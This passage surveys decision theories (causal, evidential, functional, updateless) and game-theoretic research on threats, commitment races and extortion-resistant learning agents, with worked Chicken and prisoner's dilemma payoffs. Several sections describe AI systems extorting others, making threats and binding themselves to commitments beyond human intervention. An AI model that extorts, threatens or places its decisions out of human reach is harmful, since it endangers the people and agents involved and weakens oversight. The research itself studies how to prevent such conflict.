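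CDT and EDT agree about this blackmailer, but they disagree about a different letter that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner will not pay. A homeowner who has received the letter would be glad to learn that they were going to pay, because it would mean that the house had no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying.

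But paying does not change whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. A stranger could use the letter to collect money from followers of EDT, even though it is not really a threat, since the sender has no power over termites.

| Theory | What it compares | Takes the letter as given? | Incriminating program | Termite letter |
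|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Actions, by their effects | Yes | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential | Actions, by the news they bring | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| Functional | Outputs of the decision procedure | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless | Policies, judged before any letter | No | Refuse | Refuse |

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Will MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT has many supporters in the online rationality community but few among academic decision theorists. Wolfgang Schwarz, also a philosopher, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not perfectly. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again,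 so refusing would not deter anyone.

Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to someone who has already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The example is extreme partly because the demand is so small. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If the blackmailer is less accurate, FDT recommends paying the dollar. The disagreement remains when the blackmailer is accurate enough.

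Both sides can say that their agents do better. If 10,000 agents that pay and 10,000 that refuse face the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate, all the payers receive letters and lose $10 million in total. Only nine refusers receive letters, and they lose $9 million, so the refusers do better as a group. But among agents that receive a letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000.

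Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how its followers do overall. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however the problem came about, and by that test CDT does better when the agent faces a threat. He accepts that an engineer building an agent for a whole lifetime would also count the threats that its disposition prevents. Even then, he argues, which theory is better depends on the environment, because someone might punish followers of FDT in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the punishment depends on an agent's theory rather than on what it does, but they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

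Designers have good reason to use the group totals because they choose an agent's policy before any letter arrives. Schwarz's argument is more persuasive for someone who already has a letter and has made no commitment.

FDT also has an unsolved technical problem. An agent whose procedure in fact leads it to refuse must work out what would have happened if the same procedure, given the same information, had led it to pay. This is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. Schwarz objects that FDT therefore needs special rules for such suppositions, which the paper does not provide. Nobody has a general method for working out, from observation, which things depend on an agent's decision procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard this related gap as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The gap matters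 in practice when predictions are crude. If a blackmailer guesses that a victim will pay because most people in the victim's profession do, it is unclear whether she would have guessed differently had the victim's reasoning led to refusal.

Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent wants is another way to make it refuse. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. In the incriminating program case, the agent would have to value the satisfaction of refusing at more than $999,000. Dufwenberg and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why people carried out costly threats, but there anger strengthened the threatener rather than the target.

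### Is the dispute really about commitment?

Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent can bind itself before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Followers of CDT and EDT would both pay to bind themselves to refuse, since this would stop her from sending the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT agents as acting the way they would ideally have committed themselves to act, without having to make the commitment. Some people therefore see FDT as a theory of which commitments to make rather than of which action is rational. On this view, CDT can be right about what to do once a letter has arrived, while FDT is right about which policy to adopt beforehand.

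The theories still disagree about commitments made too late to affect a blackmailer's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would, if it could, rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. If a blackmailer studied the agent yesterday, a commitment it makes today can't change her prediction, so CDT recommends exempting her. FDT still recommends refusing her, if her prediction was accurate enough.

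DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputes the idea that competition will favour agents that follow theories like FDT, arguing that it favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them better. An agent following CDT can acquire such a disposition by committing itself. Refusing when nobody could have responded to the agent's policy only costs it money. A commenter objected that if CDT agents commit themselves to behaving like followers of these theories, competition favours the theories after all. DiGiovanni replied that the two kinds of agent behave alike only where the commitment influences what others expect. An agent that commits itself early and visibly would refuse most of the threats that FDT recommends refusing, but it has to foresee them.

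### What a learner can discover about its own policy

A learning agent doesn't look ahead in this way unless its training rewards it for doing so. The manipulator who demands $100 a day shows how much depends on the way threats arise in training. Let r be the share of demands that the agent refuses. In one kind of training, a demand arrives every day whatever the agent's policy. Its average daily payoff in dollars is

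−100(1 − r) − 150r = −100 − 50r

Refusing more often always lowers this payoff, so the agent learns to pay every time and loses $100 a day.

Now suppose that many potential manipulators find out how often the agent refuses before they decide whether to approach it. Some tolerate more refusals than others, so that a demand arrives on a share 1 − r of days. The average payoff becomes

−(1 − r)(100 + 50r) = −100 + 50r + 50r²

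Refusing more often now always raises the payoff. An agent whose policy is to refuse every demand receives none, so it loses nothing. When a demand does arrive, paying still costs $50 less than refusing, but the best policy has changed from always paying to always refusing.

A learner has to compare whole policies to find that policy. It could refuse at one rate for many days while manipulators respond, then try another rate and compare the averages. Q-learning estimates the value of each response to a demand separately, and it learns to pay in both kinds of training.

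In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that estimate the value of single actions, in environments that respond directly to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent might take under it is the best available, given that the agent has that policy.

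Suppose some manipulators predict badly, so even an agent that always refuses faces a demand on 5% of days. Paying is still cheaper on those days, so always refusing is not ratifiable and the learner can't settle on it. Yet always refusing would cost only $7.50 a day on average, compared with $100 for always paying.

Bell and colleagues imagine a company that tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each morning between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving prevents enough accidents to outweigh the longer journeys, so the car learns to drive carefully. Once many such cars are in use, other drivers discover that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. The company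 could not have detected these effects in its trials, because other drivers did not yet expect the car to drive carefully. Drivers have reportedly bullied cautious self-driving cars in this way.

An agent that evaluates whole policies can avoid the problem if it knows how its environment responds. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about prediction. Here, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. Once the box is closed, taking the visible dollar always adds $1, but agents that would take it tend to find the box empty. The agent left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's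 accuracy, so it didn't have to learn how the predictor would respond.

A learner without this knowledge may fail even if it compares whole policies, especially if it changes its policy only in small steps. Suppose that each attack costs the agent $300 instead of $150, and that the share of days with a demand is still 1 − r. The average payoff is then

−100 − 100r + 200r²

The learner's payoff falls until r, the share of demands it refuses, reaches 1/4, and then rises. A learner that starts below 1/4 does worse with each small increase in r, so it learns to give in every time. It would lose nothing if it refused every demand, but it would have to make a large change in r to discover this.

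The problem is easier if manipulators respond to the agent's record of past refusals rather than to a prediction, because refusing today then causes fewer demands later. Even a learner that values single actions could discover this if its training ran long enough to include those later days and gave them enough weight.

When people supply an agent's rewards, their view of threats also affects whether it gives in. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and found that such an agent is guided by both the decision theory it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to score them. An overseer who reads a blackmail letter and then scores the agent's reply by what will probably happen next is taking the letter as given, and so will score paying higher than refusing.

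## What does a policy of refusing threats cost?

A policy of refusing threats benefits an agent only when other agents respond to it, and some opponents will not. They may be as inflexible as Bully, unable to observe the policy, or already committed when they meet the agent.

The first Chicken table shows how much such opponents matter. Suppose a share u of drivers go straight whatever anyone else does. The others go straight against an agent that gives way and swerve for one that doesn't. An agent that always gives way gets 0 from everyone. An agent that swerves only for drivers who swerve gets 30 from the responsive drivers and −30 from the rest, which averages

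30(1 − u) − 30u = 30 − 60u

Refusing is the better policy if fewer than half of drivers are unresponsive. If a driver loses 300 in a crash instead of 30, that threshold falls to one in eleven. In the more dangerous version that Lu and colleagues used, where a driver loses 1 by giving way and 100 by crashing, the threshold is one in a hundred.

An agent could limit its losses by giving way once it is sure that an opponent will never respond to its refusals. But then an opponent that can respond does better by holding out until the agent is sure and gives way.

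It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a danger. A boulder rolling towards a driver is usually a natural hazard, and the driver should swerve. But if someone pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, a policy of not swerving might have deterred them. Companies do something similar when they send complaining customers to staff who can't offer refunds. Arguing with the staff is useless, but the company might change its instructions if enough customers refused to give up.

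### The race to commit first

Some agents become unresponsive on purpose. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described how agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences could enter what he called a commitment race. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the target to give in and not retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation worth protecting. If it learns that another agent has already committed to a demand, its best response is to concede, so it gains by making its own commitment before it learns of another's.

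An agent can in effect move first in this race while acting later. If B predicts on Monday what A will commit to on Friday, and adapts to the prediction, A has in effect moved first. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, because the agent may work out that the opponent is committed and feel obliged to yield. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows little, and two agents that do so without knowing of each other's commitments will crash.

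People make threats too, yet they seldom ruin each other over them. Kokotajlo gave several reasons why AI systems might do worse. A system that can change its own code could bind itself far more firmly than a person can. It might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about its reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. Being better able to commit can also help an extortionist by making promises more believable. The same paper points out that ransomware would work better if the hacker could credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

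A target can try to stay out of the race to commit first by making itself impossible to influence. If a driver wears a blindfold and the other driver knows it, the other gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a version of this for AI systems. Suppose Alice plans to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can discourage him by making sure she can't learn of his commitment until her own is ready. This is risky because Bob may do the same, and then each must choose without knowing what the other has done, as in the original problem.

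### Can a capable agent refuse to come second?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. In his example, he and another person must agree on how to divide $10, or both get nothing. He considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person gets slightly less than $5 on average. He responds this way no matter when the other person committed to the demand, so anyone who foresees his response has no reason to race. When someone does demand $6, the policy costs Yudkowsky about 67 cents on average, because he gets about $3.33 instead of the $4 he would get by always agreeing.

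Kokotajlo accepted that a truly rational agent would probably cope, but he was less sure about the agents people will actually build. Under standard theories, an agent plays a best response, and an AI system that followed them early on might make commitments it could not undo after learning better. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described some properties a solution should have but had not derived one from first principles.

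Refusing threats is risky partly because threateners can reason the same way as their targets. A target can commit to never giving in, and a threatener can commit to always threatening, whatever the other has committed to. Each hopes the other will adapt. Either commitment works if the other side does adapt, but they crash if neither does.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar situation in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. Each can see what the other is disposed to do. The slave can escape by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since threatening such a person would be pointless. Parfit notes that this works only because the enslaver foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any such change. The enslaver later forgets that the slave has changed and repeats the usual threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses,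 and both die.

DiGiovanni makes a related criticism of the advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. The advice prevents conflict if almost all capable agents follow it, or if the other side chooses its best response to it. But an agent that follows the advice deliberately avoids adapting to the other side, so it can't be confident that the other side will adapt to it. He also doesn't expect every agent to reach the same policy, because even two agents with the same decision theory may describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence.

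A commenter suggested that an agent might inspect its opponent's code and see that the opponent would reject an excessive demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair demands. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities. But an agent committed to a high demand can likewise expect its opponent to inspect its code, see the commitment and demand less. And if experience shows that some agents never lower their demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

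The two sides' positions do differ somewhat. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be less common than fair ones, because more agents will accept a fair demand. Targets can also protect each other. Suppose that in the first Chicken table a share r of drivers refuse to yield to threats, but everyone swerves when facing a driver who swerves. A driver who can't tell which others are refusers gets 40(1 − r) − 30r on average by going straight and 30 by swerving, so threatening is worse than swerving once more than one driver in seven refuses. Drivers who would yield are then protected too, without risking a crash, so each driver would prefer that others do the refusing.

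### Conceding with a set probability

A single agent can produce the same deterrent by refusing one threat in seven, chosen at random. Mikhail Samin, developing an idea from Yudkowsky's fiction, proposed a rule of this kind for threats in general. The target concedes just often enough that the threatener would have done better with a fair deal. Let T be the threatener's payoff if the target concedes, C its payoff from a crash and F its payoff from a fair deal. If the target concedes with probability p, threatening is unprofitable when

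pT + (1 − p)C < F, or equivalently p < (F − C)/(T − C)

In Samin's version of Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. A crash gives each driver −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is a fair deal, worth 2 to each on average. The limit on how often to concede is therefore 102/105, or about 97.1%, and Samin suggests conceding 97% of the time.

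Under Samin's rule, the target loses much less from each threat than if it always refused, but more than if it always conceded. A target that concedes 97% of the time expects 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × (−100) = −3.97 from each threat, compared with −1 if it always concedes. Each threat the rule prevents gives the target a fair deal worth 2 instead. Compared with that deal, a threat leaves an agent that always concedes 3 points worse off and Samin's agent 5.97 points worse off. His rule is therefore better if it prevents more than 1 − 3/5.97, or about half, of the threats that an agent known to concede would attract. The table gives the same calculation for other policies.

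| Policy when threatened | Threatener's average payoff | Target's average payoff | Share of threats it must prevent to beat always conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 5 | −1 | – |
| Concede 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | 50% |
| Concede 90% of the time | −5.5 | −10.9 | 77% |
| Never concede | −100 | −100 | 97% |

If opponents don't respond to the policy at all, every policy below the first row loses points for no benefit. Against an opponent whose commitment is fixed, the 97% rule loses 2.97 points per encounter, and never conceding loses 99. Samin still applies his rule to opponents that seem unresponsive, because yielding to them would encourage others to become like them. He makes an exception for natural hazards, which nobody created to influence the target.

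Conceding 97% of the time is also a weak deterrent. A threatener gets 1.85 instead of 2, so a small mistake about the target or a small extra benefit from threatening could be enough to make it threaten anyway. The target also has to know the threatener's payoffs fairly accurately. If the threatener would lose only 50 in a crash, the limit falls to 52/55, or 94.5%. A target that still concedes 97% of the time then gives the threatener an average of 3.35, so threats are profitable and the target crashes in 3% of them without deterring anyone. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which is the policy in the table that loses the target the most if the threat comes anyway.

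Threateners must also be able to inspect the policy for it to deter them reliably. An agent that concedes 97% of the time has a 40% chance of conceding to 30 threats in a row, so its record may look exactly like that of an agent that always concedes. It also needs its own credible commitment to follow the random draw, because when the draw selects refusal, the agent could save 99 points by conceding anyway.

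The rule has another problem if the two sides can negotiate again after a refusal. Suppose someone dividing $10 with a follower of Yudkowsky's rule first offers $1, keeping $9. The follower accepts with a probability just below 5/9. If the follower refuses, the proposer offers an even split, which the follower accepts. The proposer averages about $7.22, well above the fair $5.

The first offer alone earns the proposer almost $5 on average, so almost any later deal takes the average above the fair amount. The follower could prevent this by rejecting all later offers, but would then lose good deals, because people sometimes return with a better offer after learning something new. Samin suggests turning down early offers and applying the rule only to the proposer's final offer. This requires the follower to know which offer is final, and the proposer has good reason to mislead them.

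### Telling a threat from a fair demand

Any policy of refusing threats depends on a baseline, an outcome against which the agent judges whether a demand is a threat. A bank that will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying is protecting its own money, and would repossess the house even if that had no effect on other borrowers. A borrower who treats the bank's warning as extortion and refuses to pay loses the house. Samin's rule also needs a figure for the fair deal, and the two sides may disagree in good faith about that figure.

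Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

These can clash. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they disagree. Each gains one point per unit, but B can use at most 50 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The most A could gain is 100 and the most B could gain is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, or about 67 units to 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117. Each thinks its own demand is fair and the other is a bully. If both have committed to refusing bullies, they end up with nothing.

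Conceding with a set probability reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. If A offers B 33 units and would keep 67, but B thinks A should get 50, then B accepts just under 75% of the time. The two therefore waste about a quarter of the computing power on average, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way for such agents to compromise. Each agent lists outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for that agent and slightly worse for the other. Neither can then gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, and they should find an outcome that both prefer to a fight unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart.

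DiGiovanni questions whether both sides would agree to take part. Suppose an AI system called Clippy expects another, Friendly, to back down without such a procedure, and fears that Friendly will demand more once it knows that a serious fight is unlikely. Clippy is then better off staying out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

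### Updateless agents with different beliefs

An updateless agent can refuse blackmail because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it received any threat. But Martín Soto argues that two such agents can still crash in Chicken, because they may start from different beliefs.

Suppose that in the first Chicken table each driver can either commit to going straight or watch the other driver first and respond. A driver who commits gets 40 if the other watches and −30 if the other has also committed. A driver who watches gets 30 if the other also watches, since both then swerve, and 0 if the other has committed. An agent that thinks the other has a 10% chance of committing expects 33 from committing and 27 from watching, so it commits. An agent that puts the chance at 40% expects 12 from committing and 18 from watching, so it watches. If these two meet, the first gets 40 and the second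 gets 0. But if two agents of the first kind meet, they crash, even though each followed the best policy given its beliefs.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions should depend on. It can't wait until it has seen all the information, because by then it is already responding to what it has learned. If its action depends on the opponent's commitment, it can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit this. Otherwise, it may deter the opponent or crash.

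Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Soto compares it to the board game Go, where a program that easily beats any human may be no better at beating a copy of itself. More capable agents could find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

DiGiovanni likewise concludes that two updateless agents that refuse to adapt to each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. He disputes the argument that capable agents will avoid conflict because both sides would be better off without it, since a strategy can be the best choice given an agent's uncertainty and still turn out badly for both sides. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds these particular arguments for that view too weak.

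The commenter who had disagreed with DiGiovanni about fair demands also asked why people should work on such problems now instead of leaving them to future AI systems, which would be better at solving them. DiGiovanni replied that early systems might face commitment races before they were good at reasoning about them, and that people might build bad commitments into those systems.

Agents that refuse threats might also lose less by making failed negotiations less destructive. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. If all the agents adopt them, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. In the first Chicken table, a driver's worst outcome apart from a crash is to swerve while the other goes straight, which gives it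 0. Two drivers with incompatible commitments would therefore each get at least 0 instead of −30. For example, if the agents' first demands clash, their programs could run a second stage that looks for an outcome both prefer to conflict. Agents that expect this protection may demand more, so each has reason to check that the other would have made the same demands without it.

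## Can a learning agent be trained to resist extortion?

An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to increase its own payoff tends to concede to an extortioner whose rule never changes. To prevent this, designers can train the agent against opponents that respond to its policy, give it a goal other than its own payoff, or fix its strategy before it meets the extortioner.

Most tests of these methods use the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent loses nothing by refusing to give in to a constant defector, so they understate how much an agent loses by resisting in Chicken.

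### Training among learners that shape each other

M-FOS learned to extort by training against naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues varied the mix of training partners in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agents are learning-aware, meaning each remembers many episodes of play and can see the other player's behaviour change from one episode to the next.

A policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high payoffs follow them, is hard to apply to shaping because a naive learner usually updates from a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on its next policy. The new method, COALA-PG, credits each action with

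(payoff in the rest of this episode) / B + (average payoff in later episodes across all B games)

and adds these credits up over the batch instead of averaging them. M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, which can drown out the slower benefit of changing the other player's behaviour.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained against naive learners discovered extortion even if it started by always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. Each learns to cooperate more because doing so against another extortioner raises its own score. For example, two players using the extortion rule with a factor of 3 hold each other to 1 point a round, but either could get 1.91 by always cooperating while the other kept its rule.

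Training in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents combines the two pressures. A learning-aware agent gains from making its cooperation conditional when it plays naive learners, so constant defection is no longer a good strategy. It also gains from demanding less when it plays other learning-aware agents. Together, these pressures led to stable cooperation between the learning-aware agents.

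A group made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. These agents update their policies only after a long series of episodes, so none of them sees another learn during the series. They therefore have no evidence that a conditional policy could change an opponent's behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that had to infer what kind of opponent they faced from the record of play. The agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the researchers trained the same networks with the M-FOS rule, the whole group defected. They also tested agents in a game where two players harvest apples and can briefly freeze each other. The apples grow faster if someone cleans a river. Agents trained with COALA-PG shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods, but they got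 naive partners to do more of the cleaning.

This training is a doubtful defence against extortion, because the agents cooperate only when each gives in to the other's demands. An extortioner that never changed its rule would get the same concession and offer nothing in return.

The experiments did not include Chicken. In that game, an agent that trains against naive learners learns to go straight, and when two such agents meet, either would do better by swerving. The mixed training should therefore reduce crashes, as it did when Lu and colleagues gradually replaced M-FOS's naive opponents with copies of M-FOS, but it doesn't determine which agent swerves.

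### Training against an opponent that finds the best response

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a network called the detective. The detective samples how the agent would behave from the current position and chooses an approximate best response. The agent learns which policy earns the highest return given that response. Because the detective has learned to exploit the agent, a policy that is easy to exploit scores badly.

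In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues then used the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coin is equivalent to defecting. They tested the agent against a search program that approximates the best response to whatever policy it faces. The program cooperated fully with this agent, but it earned more by taking coins from agents trained by POLA, a refinement of LOLA.

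The agent also defended itself against an opponent that always took the nearest coin. It averaged −0.11, compared with −0.31 for an agent that never retaliated. POLA did better, averaging −0.03. Resisting an opponent that never adapts helps here because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent under attack does better by taking coins too.

In Chicken, the method would produce a Bully, which resists threats by making its own, because it trains the agent as a Stackelberg leader. Aghajohari and colleagues saw something similar when they left self-play out of the training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent then defected in the first round and copied its opponent afterwards, and in general the policies resembled extortion. The self-play term rewards agents for doing well against their own copies, so in Chicken it would push them towards swerving, and the outcome would depend on how much weight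 the designer gave it.

### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

A designer can also pay an agent to retaliate. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running balance of help and harm. When the other player does something that raises the Reciprocator's expected payoff above what that player's usual behaviour would give, the balance goes up. Harm lowers it, and the Reciprocator's own effect on the other player is subtracted. On top of its ordinary payoff, the Reciprocator then receives

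current balance × effect of its own move on the other player's expected payoff

If the balance is negative, harming the other player earns a bonus.

In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1, M-FOS averaged −0.65 against a naive learner, which got −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, M-FOS got −0.98 and the Reciprocator got −1.06, so almost all of the extortion had disappeared.

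This resistance depends on the opponent changing its behaviour. The Reciprocator measures harm against what the other player usually does, and it updates that baseline from past games. Once an opponent has gone straight for long enough, going straight is its usual behaviour and no longer counts as harm. The bonus for retaliating then fades, and the Reciprocator becomes a naive learner, which in Chicken means it swerves. Zhou and colleagues describe the fading as a partial safeguard against retaliating when it achieves nothing. They tested Reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, but not in Chicken.

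### Fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable

An agent with a fixed strategy can't learn to give in. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for strategies that also give the extortioner a reason to stop. They call a strategy unbending if raising the extortion factor against it lowers the extortioner's payoff. An extortioner that adjusts the factor to raise its payoff therefore ends up offering an even split.

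One class of unbending strategies uses the extortioner's own algebra. Instead of the two players' gains over mutual defection, a generous strategy fixes the ratio between their shortfalls from mutual cooperation, and takes the larger shortfall itself. Suppose that, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the target enforces

3 − own score = 2 × (3 − other's score)

The target can do this by always cooperating after mutual cooperation, and by cooperating with probability 0.3 after it alone cooperated, 0.8 after it alone defected and 0.2 after mutual defection. When this target meets an extortioner with factor χ, both relations must hold, so the extortioner gets 1 + 2χ/(2χ − 1), which falls as χ rises.

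| Extortion factor | Extortioner against constant cooperation | Constant cooperator | Extortioner against the unbending strategy | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner with a factor of 3 could raise its score against the unbending strategy from 2.20 to 3 a round by becoming fair. If the extortioner never adapts, the unbending player gets 1.40 a round for as long as they play, instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in.

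Some unbending strategies work only from certain starting points. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu studied a learner whose probability of cooperating depends on whether the other player last cooperated or defected. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b.

One example of an unbending strategy cooperates with probabilities 1, 2/3, 0 and 1/4 when b is 3 and c is 1. Against it, a learner that never cooperates after a defection will learn to always cooperate after cooperation if it starts out doing so more than a fifth of the time. If it starts below a fifth, it ends up always defecting. An extortioner starts above this threshold, so it always moves towards fairness, but a more hostile learner may not. The generous strategies don't lead learners into constant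 defection in this way.

Training can produce an unbending strategy without anyone aiming for one. An optimisation algorithm designed PSO Gambler, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and researchers later found it to be unbending. According to *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), PSO Gambler's share of a simulated population stays almost constant even when the extortioners use higher extortion factors.

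These papers cover only the prisoner's dilemma, but the same construction works for the first Chicken table. The target enforces

30 − own score = 2 × (30 − other's score)

The target can resist extortion by always swerving after both players swerved, and by swerving with probability 0.5 after it alone swerved, 0.7 after it alone went straight and 0.6 after a crash. No opponent can average more than 30 points against this strategy, because the target would then average even more, and their combined average would exceed the 60 points available.

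| Opponent in Chicken | Opponent's score | Unbending driver's score | Score from always swerving instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Extorts with a factor of 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Always goes straight | 8.2 | −13.6 | 0 |

An extortioner or a Bully that can learn has a strong reason to start swerving when it faces an unbending driver. If the Bully can't learn, the unbending driver crashes in 45% of rounds and loses 13.6 points a round for nothing. It still resists, but it loses much more relative to the stakes than in the prisoner's dilemma.

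An agent in a more complicated environment would need to find such a strategy for itself. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of zero-determinant strategies to games where the players' actions also change the situation they face next.

### A learner that cares about fairness

The learning process can also have a different goal. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two ways of judging a small random change to a strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change that raises its own payoff. Under fairness-mediated team learning, the learner mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when one player is well ahead.

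Both criteria are necessary. A learner that tried only to raise the total ended up cooperating while its selfish partner defected. One that tried only to equalize payoffs got equal but low payoffs. With both criteria, a learner stuck in mutual defection occasionally cooperates, because that raises the total. Because it must also limit the gap, it cooperates only conditionally, and its selfish partner then learns that cooperating brings a higher payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma where two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, replacing one of them with a fairness-minded learner led to cooperation in most runs.

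The researchers also tested the method in the snowdrift game, which ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken. Two selfish learners often settled into a pattern where one gave way every time. When one learner was fairness-minded, the pair most often learned to give way together, if mutual swerving yields more than taking turns. The first Chicken table meets this condition, since taking turns would average 20 and mutual swerving yields 30. This is the most direct evidence that a learner can avoid being the one who swerves without simply becoming more aggressive, although its partners in these runs were still learning.

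McAvoy and colleagues tested the method against a fixed extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma by simulating learners facing the strong extortion program from the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. The selfish learner came to cooperate fully, but the fairness-minded one did not, even though refusing lowered its own payoff. The students in the Hilbe experiment behaved more like the fairness-minded learner.

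The two criteria would conflict if the other driver always went straight. If the learner swerves, the other driver is 40 points ahead. If they crash, the payoffs are equal but the total falls from 40 to −60. The learner would probably compromise by swerving in some rounds and crashing in others. That would be a kind of resistance, but the method doesn't check whether it affects the other driver.

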